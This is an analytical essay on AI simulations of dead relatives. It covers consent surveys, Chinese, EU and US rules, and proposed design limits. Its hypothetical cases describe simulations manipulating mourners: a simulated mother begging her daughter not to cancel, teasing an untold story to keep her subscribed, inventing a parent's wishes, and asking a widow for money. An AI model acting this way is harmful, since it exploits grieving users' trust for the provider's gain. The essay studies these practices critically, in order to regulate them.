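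Shi and DiFranzo also checked what companies tell the public. In 51 of 53 services for dead humans, an outsider could not reliably work out who had to give permission, and in 49, how to object was similarly unclear. Across a wider group of 93 systems, which included pet memorials and voice-cloning tools, 65 relied on the uploader's word about the person represented or left the matter unclear. The audit covered only public pages, mostly in English, and some firms may ask more after a customer signs up. Of the 53 services, 24 are static memorials, which can't hold a conversation. Still, a sister who objects to a simulation of her mother often has no account, so the public pages may be all she can see.

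### A father cannot agree for his son

Simon could have refused a piano that Henry left him, but Stay gave him no such choice about the emails. Henry could give up his own privacy by handing over his letters, but not Simon's claim to be left alone. A living father has no right to make his adult son listen to him every day, and his death doesn't give him one. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska therefore want agreement from both the dead person and the mourner.

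The dead put pressure on the living in other ways too. Henry could have left Simon £50,000 on condition that Simon talk to the simulation once a month. That would be a nasty will, but Simon could turn down the money.

A mourner's agreement has limits too. Rebecca was willing to talk in the week after the funeral, but that is weak evidence of what she wanted months later. Bianca accepted advertising, but the simulation would have influenced her most through recommendations she didn't recognise as advertising. Mourners can also reasonably ask to be influenced. A widower who keeps forgetting his blood-pressure tablets might want his simulated wife to nag him, as she used to. If she had agreed to that before she died, and he could stop it when he liked, it is hard to see who could object.

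### What people say they want

In August 2023, 222 American adults took part in a survey experiment about Catherine, a fictional woman in her twenties who dies in a car crash. Her friends consider paying a company to recreate her as a "virtual android" from her texts, recordings and pictures. When her wishes were unknown, 11% of participants thought this was socially acceptable, compared with 27% when they were told that her parents had agreed.

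Each participant was then randomly assigned to read either that Catherine herself had agreed to the plan or that she had objected. The plan was acceptable to 58% of the first group and 3% of the second. Her own wishes therefore mattered far more than her parents' did, although a quarter of the first group still found the plan unacceptable.

When participants also imagined being Catherine, 59% would have refused and 28% would have agreed. These figures are relevant to choosing the best default rule for people who leave no instructions. An opt-in rule allows simulations only of people who have agreed, while an opt-out rule allows simulations of anyone who has not objected.

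Suppose someone puts a value *b* on their own simulation, which is negative if they dislike the idea, and *e* is the trouble of recording a wish. Under opt-in, people record a yes only if *b* is greater than *e*. Under opt-out, they record a no only if *b* is less than −*e*. The rules give different results only for people whose *b* is between −*e* and *e*, who don't care enough to fill in a form. Opt-out would allow simulations of all of them, including those who mildly dislike the idea. Opt-in also saves paperwork when most people are against being simulated. In a group of 100 people like these participants, if everyone with a preference recorded it when the rule required them to, opt-in would need 28 forms and opt-out 59. The study tentatively favours opt-in.

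The model is less convincing about mourners. A man might mildly dislike being simulated, even though the simulation would comfort his widow enormously. The study describes such cases as unrealistic, because families usually respect each other's wishes and relatives could pay someone to agree. Neither reason applies when someone dies suddenly without having mentioned the subject. An opt-in rule would also have prohibited Barbeau's conversations with the Jessica simulation.

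The experiment was also small, and its questions were about friends and an android, which may have put people off more than a widow with a chatbot would. Participants judged only whether anyone should simulate Catherine, not what the simulation might be used for.

A nationwide American survey by the law professors Yonathan Arbel and Alberto Lopez is more useful for that. They report in *Governing Generative AI Beyond the Grave* (2025) that the public broadly supports family-controlled memorials and educational uses, but overwhelmingly rejects commercial and political uses, even by relatives. On this evidence, most people would let Bianca talk to Laura but not rent Laura out to advertisers. Arbel and Lopez want courts to presume the same when the dead have left no instructions. Their proposal would have allowed Barbeau's simulation if courts counted a fiancé as family. It would have ruled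 out the simulated politicians in Indonesia and India unless the dead men had agreed. It wouldn't stop Peter, though, because a simulation of Father at Ruth's kitchen table looks like a family memorial.

People may feel differently about simulating themselves than about simulating those they love. In the Ontario survey that Now Toronto reported, 76% would not want their partner turned into a chatbot. A commercial survey of 3,000 people, covered by TechRadar, found that a third of millennials and a quarter of Generation Z wanted to preserve themselves with AI. If both results are right, some people would like to leave behind a simulation that their partner doesn't want, which is roughly the mistake Henry made.

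### What the law gives the dead

Data protection law does little to protect the dead. Spitale and Germani note that the GDPR, the European Union's main privacy law, does not cover dead people's data, although member states may make their own rules. Van Kempen, Jarin and Georgiou find the same gap in California's and Brazil's privacy laws in *Dead Men Tell No Tales* (2025). Those laws let people demand that their data be deleted, but are written as if the person asking is always alive. The EU's AI Act defines a deepfake as content resembling "existing persons", which may leave out the dead.

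Company policies sometimes offer more protection. Somebody made a Character.AI chatbot using the identity of Jennifer Crecente, a murdered young woman, and after a public outcry the company acknowledged that this had broken its rules. In a small test by van Kempen and colleagues, ChatGPT declined to impersonate a dead person and Replika agreed. Mourners do use ChatGPT for this, however, so its refusal in one test is not much of a safeguard.

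Rights in a person's likeness are stronger, but they mainly help people whose likeness is worth money. ElderLawAnswers' *AI and the Digital Afterlife* (2026), an estate-planning guide, describes laws in California and New York that let estates control commercial uses of a dead person's image or voice. Val Kilmer's estate agreed to an AI version of him that appears for more than an hour in the film *As Deep as the Grave*. Tennessee strengthened protection for voices in 2024, and since June 2026 Washington state has allowed penalties of up to $3,000 for each deceptive digital likeness. A federal proposal, the NO FAKES Act, would also focus on commercial use. None of these measures clearly stops a relative from making a private simulation from old emails.

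Arbel and Lopez point out that most people lack the fame to claim such rights. Laura's voice was worth almost nothing on the open market, but it was valuable for influencing one person, and MaNana sold advertisers access to that person.

Likeness rights also usually pass to heirs, who can then license them. This protects a family against strangers but would not protect Ruth from Peter, and it gives relatives the commercial power that most people in Arbel and Lopez's survey did not want them to have.

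Some lawyers would rather give the dead a veto. In *The Law of Digital Resurrection*, Haneman (2025) proposes a right to have a dead person's data deleted, instead of a right to control simulations through a will. Without the letters and recordings, nobody can make a good likeness. Deletion could work for data on a company's servers, but Laura's voice messages are on Bianca's phone, and few people would want a court to make her erase them. *A Right to Be Left Dead*, in the California Law Review, argues for a narrow right against unauthorised simulation, which important interests of the living could override.

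A "do not simulate" instruction would forbid only the chatbot and let Bianca keep the messages. Shi and DiFranzo mention a proposal by the legal scholar Edina Harbinja and colleagues for an enforceable "do not bot me" clause. Samuel Hoy Brown VII, whose article Jotwell reviewed in 2025, recommends that wills expressly allow or forbid simulation. A plain yes or no would not distinguish consent to being simulated from consent to being used to persuade. A more useful clause might allow stories for the grandchildren but forbid advertising, advice about money, and messages the recipient had not asked for.

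Someone would also have to enforce the clause. The natural choice is an executor, who may be the same relative who wants the simulation. A clause in Henry's will would protect only Henry's wishes, so to stop the emails, Simon would need rules that protect living users, such as China's.

ElderLawAnswers also advises people who do want to be simulated to set aside a fund to pay the subscription for decades, like a fund for the upkeep of a grave. It suggests they name someone with the power to switch the simulation off, which Henry didn't do.

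## China's 2026 rules on simulated relatives, compared with European and American law

On 27 December 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China (国家互联网信息办公室, 2025), the national internet regulator, published draft rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities and interact emotionally with their users. A sentence in Article 13 would have barred providers from simulating the relatives of elderly users, or other people with a specific relationship to them, which would have closed much of the market for simulated relatives.

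The ban did not mention death, so it covered simulations of a living son in another city as well as of a dead husband. It would have prohibited the calls that some of Super Brain's customers reportedly use to hide a death from an elderly relative. It made no exception for a widow who wanted the simulation and knew what it was. The draft did not define "elderly", but Chinese law generally counts people as elderly from age 60.

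The regulator and four other government bodies issued the final rules, the Interim Measures, on 10 April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. The final rules do not contain the ban. シティユーワ法律事務所's *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), a Japanese law firm's full translation, has one article about elderly users. It requires providers to guide these users towards healthy use, display safety risks prominently and respond promptly when these users ask for help.

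The final rules ban virtual relatives for minors but allow a widowed grandmother to have a simulated husband. The draft would have barred her from having one, while letting a guardian agree to an emotional companion for a child. Under the draft, Sam, the eight-year-old in the Cambridge scenario, could therefore have had a simulated mother if his father agreed.

The regulator does not seem to have publicly explained the change. CGTN (2026), a state broadcaster, reported on the day of release that an official had acknowledged AI's benefits in elderly care. But the draft had also encouraged companionship for old people, so this doesn't explain why the regulator dropped the ban. Perhaps officials decided that the ban conflicted with encouraging companionship, since a lonely widower may want his late wife's company most. The ban would also have been hard to enforce, because a provider would have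 had to know the user's age and whether the character he talked to was based on his late wife or invented.

One argument for keeping the ban was that old people have lost more relatives than the young, and many have savings. The ban would have protected Margaret, the widow in the earlier example, from a simulation of her husband that asked her for £40,000. But it would also have denied her eight months of conversations that she may have valued. Nobody has measured whether simulated relatives influence people over 60 more than people of 40.

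In *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, Chinese legal scholars 董 and 汪 (2026) criticise the final rules for using a single standard to identify vulnerable people, and propose taking their mental state into account. A 40-year-old woman whose husband died last week gets no special protection under the rules, although she may need it more than a healthy 70-year-old man whose father died decades ago.

### What providers in China have to do

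The Measures apply to services that imitate a person's character, thinking and way of communicating and keep up an emotional interaction with the public in China. A simulated mother fits this description. Customer service, question-answering and work assistants are exempt if they involve no continuing emotional interaction, so it is not entirely clear how the Measures treat home-made simulations. If a man pastes his mother's letters into a work assistant and talks to "her" every night, he has turned an exempt product into something like a regulated one, and the company may not know.

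Foreign services are probably exempt too. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) notes that the Measures, unlike China's earlier rules on generative AI, do not mention foreign providers.

| Subject | Draft of December 2025 | Final Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated relatives for the elderly | Banned | Allowed, with prominent risk warnings |
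| Emotional companions for minors | Allowed with a guardian's consent | No virtual relatives or partners |
| Manipulation | No manipulative algorithms, misleading information or "emotional traps" that lead users into unreasonable decisions | No emotional manipulation or similar methods that lead users into unreasonable decisions and harm their lawful interests |
| Leaving a conversation | The provider must stop when asked | It must stop, and may not obstruct the user by continuing the interaction |
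| Long sessions | A reminder to pause after two hours | A reminder about time every two hours |
| Talk of suicide | A human takes over the conversation | The provider must intervene and call an emergency contact |
| Fines of its own | None | Up to 200,000 yuan |

The new wording on manipulation is narrower in one way that matters to mourners, because it no longer names misleading information as a forbidden method, as the draft did. That term fits well the invented wish that led Helen to turn down a good offer for her half of the house. Under the final text, a regulator would have to treat the invention as emotional manipulation or something similar, and show that it harmed Helen's interests.

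Requests for money are easier to judge. The Chinese law firm Han Kun, in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (2026), takes the clause to cover improper encouragement to spend and investment advice. A separate clause forbids providers from flattering users so much that the users become dependent and their real relationships suffer. Providers also may not make replacing social contact or controlling users' minds a goal of their service.

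The rule on leaving is the most precise. A user can ask to stop by pressing a button, speaking or typing a keyword, and the provider may not continue the conversation to delay the user's exit. All five lines that kept people chatting with the companion Jessie would probably break this rule, even Jessie's hint that she had one more thing to say. A transcript would be enough to prove a violation, so a regulator wouldn't have to show that the user was grieving, dependent or worse off.

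But the rule covers only the end of a conversation. A company could let the daughter leave in the evening and have her simulated mother message her the next morning.

The reminders are likely to do less. Providers must make clear to users that they are talking to AI and show a pop-up to anyone who seems dependent. They must also remind people about the time after every two hours of continuous use. (Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026) reports that only dependent users get this reminder, but in the translated text it applies to everyone.) Someone who talked to a simulation for 20 minutes every night for ten years would never see the two-hour reminder.

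Han Kun's lawyers expect people who clearly know they are talking to a machine to be much less likely to become dependent on it. The studies of mourners in Colorado and China give little support for this, because the mourners were moved even though they knew it was a machine.

A less noticed duty could help with the largest losses. If a provider finds that a user is suffering or about to suffer a major loss of property, it must step in and promptly contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. A bank clerk might do the same for an old woman sending her savings to a stranger, but Margaret's £40,000 was going to the provider itself. And if Ruth had to name an emergency contact when she signed up, she might well have named her son Peter, who was secretly editing what her simulated husband told her.

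Users can also copy and delete their chat records, so Helen would have hers to search.

### What a breach costs

A provider that breaks the Measures usually faces a warning and an order to correct the violation, unless another law sets a penalty. If it refuses or the case is serious, officials can order it to stop the service and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan. The fine rises to between 100,000 and 200,000 yuan if the violation endangers someone's life or health and has harmful consequences. Latham & Watkins converts the two maximums to about $15,000 and $30,000.

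These are small sums for a technology company. At $15 a month, 84 customers who each stayed an extra year would cover the lower maximum. The order to stop is a much greater threat. App stores must also check that a service has completed its safety assessment, and remove it if it breaks the rules.

The Measures require providers to handle complaints but do not create a right to compensation. A mourner who had spent her savings would have to use another law to recover them, such as a Chinese equivalent of those under which Jane Lyon and others sued.

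### The closures of 15 July

Providers could still legally simulate an adult's dead relatives after 15 July, but some large companies removed companions from their chatbots altogether. Sixth Tone reports that Alibaba shut down Qianwen's companion service that day. ByteDance discontinued Doubao's but gave users three months to move their data to a sister app, Maoxiang, before permanent deletion on 15 October. Tencent had already removed companions from Yuanbao on 30 June.

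According to Sixth Tone, companies had already been tightening control of their AI companions, primarily because of sexually suggestive chats. The policy that affected a simulated grandmother on Doubao was aimed mostly at virtual girlfriends, and grief was probably not the main reason for it.

Sixth Tone mentions that users of Chinese companion apps had recreated dead relatives, but it quotes none of them about the closures. Most of the mourners Li and Lan interviewed had used Doubao, and any who still did in July had to move the simulation, copy its chats or give it up.

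Moving a simulation to a different app may not have preserved everything, because the new app may use another model or store less of the history. A mourner who had spent months correcting how the simulation talked might have had to start again.

ByteDance's offer also shows the advantage a company gains by controlling a simulated relative. A granddaughter who wanted to keep the same simulated grandmother past the deletion date had a strong reason to accept Maoxiang, whatever its price or terms. ByteDance didn't need to pressure her. She could instead have copied the chats and taken them to a competitor. Sixth Tone reports that many users moved from Doubao and Qianwen to several other chatbots, which began to require proof of identity.

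Rules meant to protect people from emotional dependence contributed to the closures, which presumably did the most harm to people who depended on their simulations. The Measures require a provider to tell users before it stops a service, or to publish a notice promptly if it can't. They do not require a transition period or any support for people who lose a companion. Doubao gave users three months, while Qianwen's closure was immediate.

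### A draft about whose face it is

China's regulator proposed separate rules for digital humans in April 2026 and took comments until 6 May. Han Kun's lawyers say the Measures cover how a chatbot behaves towards people, while this draft covers whose identity the chatbot uses. They cite dead relatives as an identity that can deepen a user's attachment. This distinction resembles the one between an ordinary chatbot's influence and the leverage of a simulated relative.

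The draft would require a company to get separate consent before using someone's sensitive personal information to build a digital human, and to cancel the digital human if that person withdrew consent. Because the dead can't withdraw consent, the draft has separate provisions on using their likeness. It would also require the digital human to carry a prominent label at all times. A label that stays on the screen is harder to forget than the disclosure at the start of Christopher Pelkey's video, though it wouldn't show who had written the words.

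The draft would impose duties on people who use such services as well as on the companies that provide them, including a duty to disclose that the digital human is artificial. If the final rules treated Peter as the user who presents "Father" to Ruth, he would have to tell her that "Father" is artificial. Ruth already knows that, but she would also need to know that her son had edited it, which this disclosure would not cover.

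### Is grief a vulnerability in European law?

The European Union's AI Act bans some kinds of influence. Its bans have applied since 2 February 2025, and national authorities have been able to enforce them since 2 August 2025, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. Article 5(1)(b) forbids AI systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities to distort their behaviour in a way that causes, or is likely to cause, significant harm. It covers vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, but does not list grief.

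A mourner's lawyer could argue that grief is among the vulnerabilities the EU AI Act covers. Prolonged grief disorder is a diagnosis, and a severe and lasting case might count as a disability. Widowhood might seem to count as a social situation, although the Act's examples are people in extreme poverty and ethnic or religious minorities. A widow left poor by the loss of her husband's income might qualify because of her poverty.

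Margaret, who is 72, could rely on her age only if the company exploited that particular vulnerability. If the simulated Alan's request would have worked just as well on a widow of 40, Margaret's age was not what made it work. The *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, which are not binding, also advise reading the bans narrowly because they carry the Act's highest fines. The bans therefore probably do not cover ordinary grief in a healthy, financially secure adult, even in the week after the funeral.

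The other ban, Article 5(1)(a), suits mourners better because it protects everybody. It has four conditions:

1. Somebody puts an AI system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
2. The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques.
3. These techniques aim to distort a person's behaviour, or have that effect, by seriously weakening the person's ability to make an informed decision. The person then makes a decision that they would not otherwise have made.
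4. The decision causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

Grief can help to meet the second condition even though it isn't a listed vulnerability, because the Commission says manipulative techniques typically exploit psychological weaknesses or circumstances that make people easier to influence. One of its examples is a system that uses an individual's personal data to write highly persuasive messages. The law firm Wiggin notes that the Commission's guidelines also mention chatbots that impersonate others.

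Under the Commission's interpretation, the ban can apply even when people recognize an attempt to influence them but can't resist it. It therefore need not matter whether mourners who use simulated relatives are only pretending.

The ban also covers manipulation that nobody intended. A model may learn manipulative techniques from its training data, or because people who helped train it rated them highly. Unlike undue influence, the ban therefore doesn't require a human influencer, and it would be enough that the system behaved manipulatively. A provider has a defence if the manipulation was incidental and the provider had taken suitable precautions against significant harm.

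Many complaints will fail on the third and fourth conditions. A mourner must have made a decision that she would not otherwise have made, and proving this would require a good estimate of the simulation's influence, which nobody has. The harm must also be significant. Losing £40,000 surely qualifies, but losing £15 a month probably doesn't.

The fourth condition also covers harm to other people, so Anna's lost share of the house could meet it even though Ruth was the one deceived. But the Act does not regulate people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so it probably doesn't apply to Peter. Anna would have to argue that the provider should have foreseen and prevented relatives secretly editing simulations.

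Fines for violating these bans can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum reported that no authority had announced any action under the bans by early 2026. Separately, Italy's data protection authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million, according to Han Kun's lawyers. They add that some members of the European Parliament want to classify AI companions as high-risk.

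Since 2 August 2026 providers in the EU have also had to tell people when they are talking to AI, unless it is obvious. The revision of the Act that year did not change this date. Morais Leitão's *European Parliament approves Digital Omnibus package on AI* (2026) notes that Parliament left the transparency duties largely unchanged in June. The revision gives generative systems already on the market more time, but only to mark their output in a way that software can detect. A mourner who wrote her mother's description herself will learn nothing from the disclosure, but it could help an elderly woman whose family had not told her that her son was dead and that a replica was making his weekly calls.

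### California and New York

New York's law on AI companions took effect on 5 November 2025. Operators must tell users at the start of a conversation, and at least every three hours if it continues, that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243 took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires a similar disclosure when a reasonable person could mistake the chatbot for a human. *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them* (Singer and Sheehan, 2026) compares California's three-hour break reminder with China's two-hour one, although California requires the reminder only for users the operator knows to be minors.

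Both states also require companies to have a procedure for users who talk about suicide, and to refer them to crisis services. Chinese and American rules overlap most on suicide, and Frank Bishop's suicide after a medium's messages shows that the danger is real for the bereaved. A simulated husband might write "We'll be together soon" without mentioning death, and a filter that looks for words like "suicide" would miss it. China's Measures forbid even hinting at suicide, which could cover such a message. The American procedures mainly govern what a company does when a user mentions suicide, so a hint from the simulation might not trigger them.

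Neither state bans emotional manipulation of adults. Xin Yanyan of Fudan University compares the two state laws with China's draft in *价值嵌入与程序防御*, 辛 (2026). Xin describes the American approach as a procedural defence of individual choice, which leaves users to decide what kind of relationship they want with a chatbot and to accept the consequences, except in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach treats users as vulnerable and is meant to build social values into the product.

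The contrast describes these particular laws fairly but leaves out American courts. A Florida mother sued Character.AI after her son's suicide. Han Kun's lawyers report that, early in the case, the judge declined to assume that free-speech law protected the chatbot's output and was willing to treat the app's design as a question of product liability. The parties later settled, so the court never decided whether the design was defective.

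Singer and Sheehan see China and the American states as parallel experiments, with China relying on detailed instructions from a regulator and the states on the threat of lawsuits. Lawsuits may work poorly for mourners, who are unlikely to sue while they still use the simulation. A regulator can act before they are disillusioned, though it may never find out what the simulation wrote to them.

### A mother who begs her daughter not to cancel

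Suppose Grace, 45, pays $15 a month to talk to a simulation of her mother. One evening she types that she is going to cancel and says goodnight. The simulation replies, "Please don't. I couldn't bear to lose you twice." Grace talks to it for another half hour and keeps the subscription for another year, which costs her $180.

| Law | In force since | Most relevant rule | What the provider risks |
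|---|---|---|---|
| China's Interim Measures | 15 July 2026 | It may not prolong a conversation after the user asks to leave | An order to correct or stop the service, and a fine of up to 100,000 yuan |
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | 2 February 2025 | No manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | Up to €35 million or 7% of turnover |
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | 2 August 2026 | It must tell people they are talking to AI | Up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
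| New York's companion law | 5 November 2025 | It must tell users they are not talking to a human | Up to $15,000 a day |
| California's SB 243 | 1 January 2026 | It must tell users who might be misled that the chatbot is artificial | A lawsuit for at least $1,000 per violation |

In China, the extra half hour would probably break the rule on leaving, because Grace had said goodnight. It is less certain that the plea would also break the rule on manipulation. The regulator would have to decide that paying $15 a month was unreasonable and harmed her, and she may have enjoyed the conversations. If she had pressed a cancel button and the plea had appeared on that page, the rule on leaving would be harder to apply, because it covers ending an interaction and does not mention ending a contract.

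The Measures would forbid the simulated mother altogether if Grace were 15. The draft would also have forbidden it if she were 65, but the final rules do not.

The plea looks manipulative under the EU's AI Act, but the Act also requires significant harm, and $180 hardly qualifies. Grace would need to show that the plea led to something worse, such as months of not seeing friends or going to work. One plea would rarely be enough, though a plea every time she tried to leave might be.

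European consumer law may protect Grace better than the AI Act's new bans, and the Commission's guidelines confirm that it still applies alongside the Act. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005 bans aggressive sales practices. In judging whether a practice is aggressive, authorities must consider whether the trader knowingly exploited a misfortune serious enough to impair the customer's judgement, and whether it put up disproportionate barriers to ending the contract. A mother's death is such a misfortune, and a company that simulates the mother must know about it. The directive doesn't require significant harm, only that the practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision about buying or cancelling that they would not otherwise take.

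In New York and California, a provider could display every required notice and still send the plea. Grace could not sue under SB 243, because begging does not violate it. A product liability claim would probably fail too, since courts generally expect an injury beyond lost money. California's automatic renewal law is more useful, because it entitles people who subscribed online to cancel online without steps that obstruct or delay them. The company would answer that the cancel button was always available and that nobody stopped Grace from pressing it.

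The provider could avoid most of these problems with a gentler message. When Grace says she is cancelling, the simulation might write, "All right, love. There was something about your father I meant to tell you, but it can wait." It then stops, as China's rules require. Grace's father never talked about himself, so she comes back the next evening to ask what it was.

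## Which limits on design, sale and use would help

Current laws would be hard to use to stop a provider from having Grace's simulated mother hint at an untold story about her father. Researchers have proposed tighter limits, and the court cases suggest others. Nobody seems to have tested any of them by giving some mourners a restricted simulation and others an unrestricted one, so we can only judge each limit by what it would have changed in known cases and what mourners would lose. A limit that stops the provider may also fail to prevent influence by a relative or an outsider, or influence that comes from the dead person's own instructions or from a model that nobody is directing.

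### No selling in the dead person's voice

In a University of Cambridge statement, Hollanek recommends design protocols that keep simulations of the dead out of advertising and off social media. Spitale and Germani would also rule out political persuasion. A ban on these uses would remove the provider's most direct way to use its influence and stop advertisers from buying that influence, but it wouldn't affect relatives. It would disadvantage people like Bianca, who couldn't afford €50 a month, although a company could still show her ordinary advertisements beside the conversation.

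The main objection is that selling is hard to define. Recommendations are a poor test, because a simulated father who recommends the paint he used for thirty years is a good likeness, and StoryFile's idea of asking mourners about their favourite jerseys involves no recommendation. A better test is whether the provider, or somebody paying it, gains from the remark.

The experiments on farewells suggest a further limit, though this is an inference and not one of the published proposals. The company would handle prices, renewals and cancellations under its own name. Once Grace mentioned cancelling, the company would have to answer her itself instead of replying as her simulated mother. A determined company could still have the simulation tell her the story about her father a day earlier.

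### Leaving the role for money, wills, votes and medicine

On these subjects the software could stop speaking as the dead person and switch to a neutral voice. The list is an inference from cases such as Lyon v Home, but Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *Afterglow*, propose something similar for dead pets. They built a memorial app in which a simulated pet writes short letters to its owner, and they want to stop the pet from giving diagnoses, life advice or verdicts on euthanasia.

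Twenty bereaved pet owners discussed the app in group sessions. One said that life advice from the simulated cat would feel like "a chatbot pretending to be my cat". This is weak support for barring a simulated mother from giving life advice, because real mothers give it.

In the app's second version, the designers told users that the letters were symbolic and written by AI, but the hidden instructions still had the model write as the pet, from a place called Rainbow Planet, and imply that it was near. This partly undid the limit they had meant to place on the pet's authority. A rule about money therefore needs a separate check on each reply before the mourner sees it. The check would catch a line about the house whether it came from Peter, a hijacker, the dead man or the model. The provider could switch it off, so somebody outside the company would have to audit it.

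The rule would deprive some mourners of practical help. Morris and Brubaker foresee simulations that help a widow find bank accounts and passwords. The software could still show her what her husband wrote about his pension, presented as his own note, but the simulation of him could no longer tell her what to do with it.

The most serious objection is that influence over money often starts with other subjects. Helen refused a good offer because of an invented remark about keeping the family together, made months before anyone mentioned a sale. But a rule that covered everything the dead might have wanted or felt would also take away the forgiveness that comforted the 24-year-old in China. The pet owners also wanted reassurance about euthanasia, though they found an unqualified "you did the right thing" hollow when it came from a machine. A short list of forbidden subjects seems better, even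 though it misses Helen's case, because a long one would forbid most of what mourners come for.

### Marking or refusing invented memories

Spitale and Germani want simulations to preserve and not invent, which would rule out new memories. A milder version, in line with Helena Ward's argument, would allow inventions if they were marked. Software would compare each claim about the past with the dead person's letters and recordings, link to any passage that supports it, and label unsupported claims as guesses.

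This is one of the few limits that address what a model does when nobody is directing it. With it in place, the woman in China would have learned that no record mentioned the scarf. It would also expose Peter's line about the house, unless he had added a forged letter to the archive.

If simulations had to label whatever they invented, one made from a 100-word description would need a label on almost every sentence, and its user would soon stop reading them. Labelling only claims about what the dead person did or wanted would be less tiresome. A simulation that refused to invent anything could only quote, as Fredbot did. Morris and Brubaker add that accuracy can hurt, because people tend to remember the dead kindly and a faithful archive could keep reminding a son of his father's temper.

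Labels may also wear off. Helen could forget the label along with the chatbot and still remember what her mother "always wanted".

### Speaking about the dead instead of as them

Morris and Brubaker present having the simulation speak as a narrator, rather than as the relative, as a design choice that may lower the risk of mistaking the machine for the person. They add that no choice is right for every case. The evidence for making it a rule is poor. Participants in *Designing Conversations with the Dead* tried both versions, and Shi and DiFranzo point out that these participants crossed the intended boundary between narrator and relative. The rule might therefore block none of the five sources of influence, while taking the first-person voice away from mourners who want it.

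One advantage of a narrator is that it can write "her letters don't mention the house" and stay in character, whereas a simulated mother can't easily admit that she has no idea what she wanted. So the third person may work best as the neutral voice for money and wills, with the mourner free to choose either voice the rest of the time.

### No unprompted contact

Morris and Brubaker suggest that simulations should perhaps never start a conversation. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would confine them to a dedicated platform and forbid reminders outside it. Part of the reasoning comes from the psychologists Stroebe and Schut, who describe mourners as moving back and forth between facing the loss and rebuilding their lives. Mourners need some control over when they switch, and an unprompted message from a simulated mother during a cheerful lunch takes that control away.

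A rule against unprompted messages would have spared Simon his father's emails. It would also stop a provider from messaging a daughter the morning after she logged off, which China's rule on leaving doesn't cover. The simulation of Peter would have to wait for Ruth to open the app, though it could then bring up the house.

Some people want a simulated relative to contact them unprompted, such as a widower who forgets his blood-pressure tablets. A setting that stays off until the mourner turns it on would suit most of them. This limit probably burdens mourners less than any other.

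### Easy exit and a planned ending

Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn (2026), in *"Death" of a Chatbot*, studied how people cope when a relationship with a chatbot ends. They used a language model to search 307,717 posts from five Reddit communities for accounts of these endings, and read about 800 posts closely. The chatbots were mostly companions, not simulations of the dead.

Users who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to undo it. One kept archives of old conversations and repeatedly fed them into the chatbot, knowing that "she will glitch, and die again". People who had ended the relationship themselves more often wrote as though it was over, even when ending it had hurt. One had made strict rules, including no "one last message".

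These findings support letting mourners decide when to stop. But people who chose to stop may already have been readier to do so, and Reddit posts can't show whether the choice itself helped.

Poonsiriwong and colleagues also designed screens for a planned ending. They draw the companion as a cloud, because people expect clouds to disperse, and in one version the chatbot suggests that it is time to finish. They have not tested the designs. If a simulated mother announced that she was leaving, the scene would resemble a second deathbed. Jang Ji-Sung, who never got to say goodbye to her daughter, might have welcomed such a farewell, but a son who had been with his mother when she died might not.

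A provider could also use a farewell scene to give one last hint. It would be safer to complete the cancellation first and then offer a farewell to those who want one. This order is an inference from the experiment with Jessie.

Other published ideas for ending simulations have awkward side effects. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska would retire simulations automatically after a long period of disuse, as Google does with accounts left inactive for at least two years. But one of the pet owners wanted to stay away without guilt and still find the dog happy on coming back. Morris and Brubaker suggest that software could detect overuse and respond by cutting its hours or becoming a poorer likeness. If the likeness got worse, a widow whose husband had dementia would watch him decline a second time.

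An end date that the mourner can extend looks more promising. In Shi and DiFranzo's sessions, 15 of the 20 pet owners imagined using the app for between several months and a year, though these were guesses and concerned pets. Still, a subscription that stopped after a year unless the mourner renewed it would deal with Alan's slow ten-year charge better than any court could, provided the company, not Alan, asked for the renewal.

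Mourners also need a way to move the simulation to another service. Poonsiriwong and colleagues want companies to let users export their records in open formats. This would weaken any threat to withdraw the simulation, because the mourner could rebuild it elsewhere. But it would also put a complete copy of the dead person's voice and letters on a laptop that somebody could steal.

### A record of who changed the instructions

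A dated record of changes to the instructions would have shown Ruth that Peter had added a line about the house, and on which evening. This proposal is an inference from her case, but similar ones have been published. Spitale and Germani argue that users should know what data went into a simulation and who controls it, and Shi and DiFranzo call for a ledger of where a memorial's material came from.

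The record would work well against relatives and against outsiders who log in with a stolen password. It would also show instructions left by the dead person and, if the provider recorded them honestly, the provider's own changes. It would help even when nobody had interfered. If "Father" talked about the house and no instruction mentioned it, Ruth would know that the model had probably made up what he said.

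Reading the instructions could spoil the conversation for some mourners, since few people want to see a line telling their simulated husband to be affectionate. The software could alert them when the instructions change and show the text only on request.

The objection is that some control isn't exercised through readable text. A company that retrained its model to sound lonelier at the end of the month could truthfully record "model updated". Most people also ignore logs, so the record might help Anna, after her mother's death, more than it helps Ruth.

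### Consent and age limits

Spitale and Germani would allow a simulation only if the person authorised it while alive and the mourner also agreed. Hollanek and Nowaczyk-Basińska also support consent from both sides, but they think a ban on simulations without it would be unworkable because companies can't easily verify what a dead person wanted. They would have the service ask whoever uploads the dead person's letters questions such as whether the two ever discussed how that person would like to be remembered.

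Requiring the mourner's consent protects people like Simon from instructions left by the dead. Requiring consent from the person being simulated, given before death, does less to limit influence, because no one can approve in advance every sentence a model will write. It would still stop strangers from making unauthorised simulations, at least on services that checked for consent.

People who die in accidents or killings rarely leave written consent to be simulated, and their families have the highest rates of prolonged grief disorder. A strict consent rule would therefore exclude many of the people most likely to benefit if simulations help with severe grief, though it would also happen to protect them if simulations do harm.

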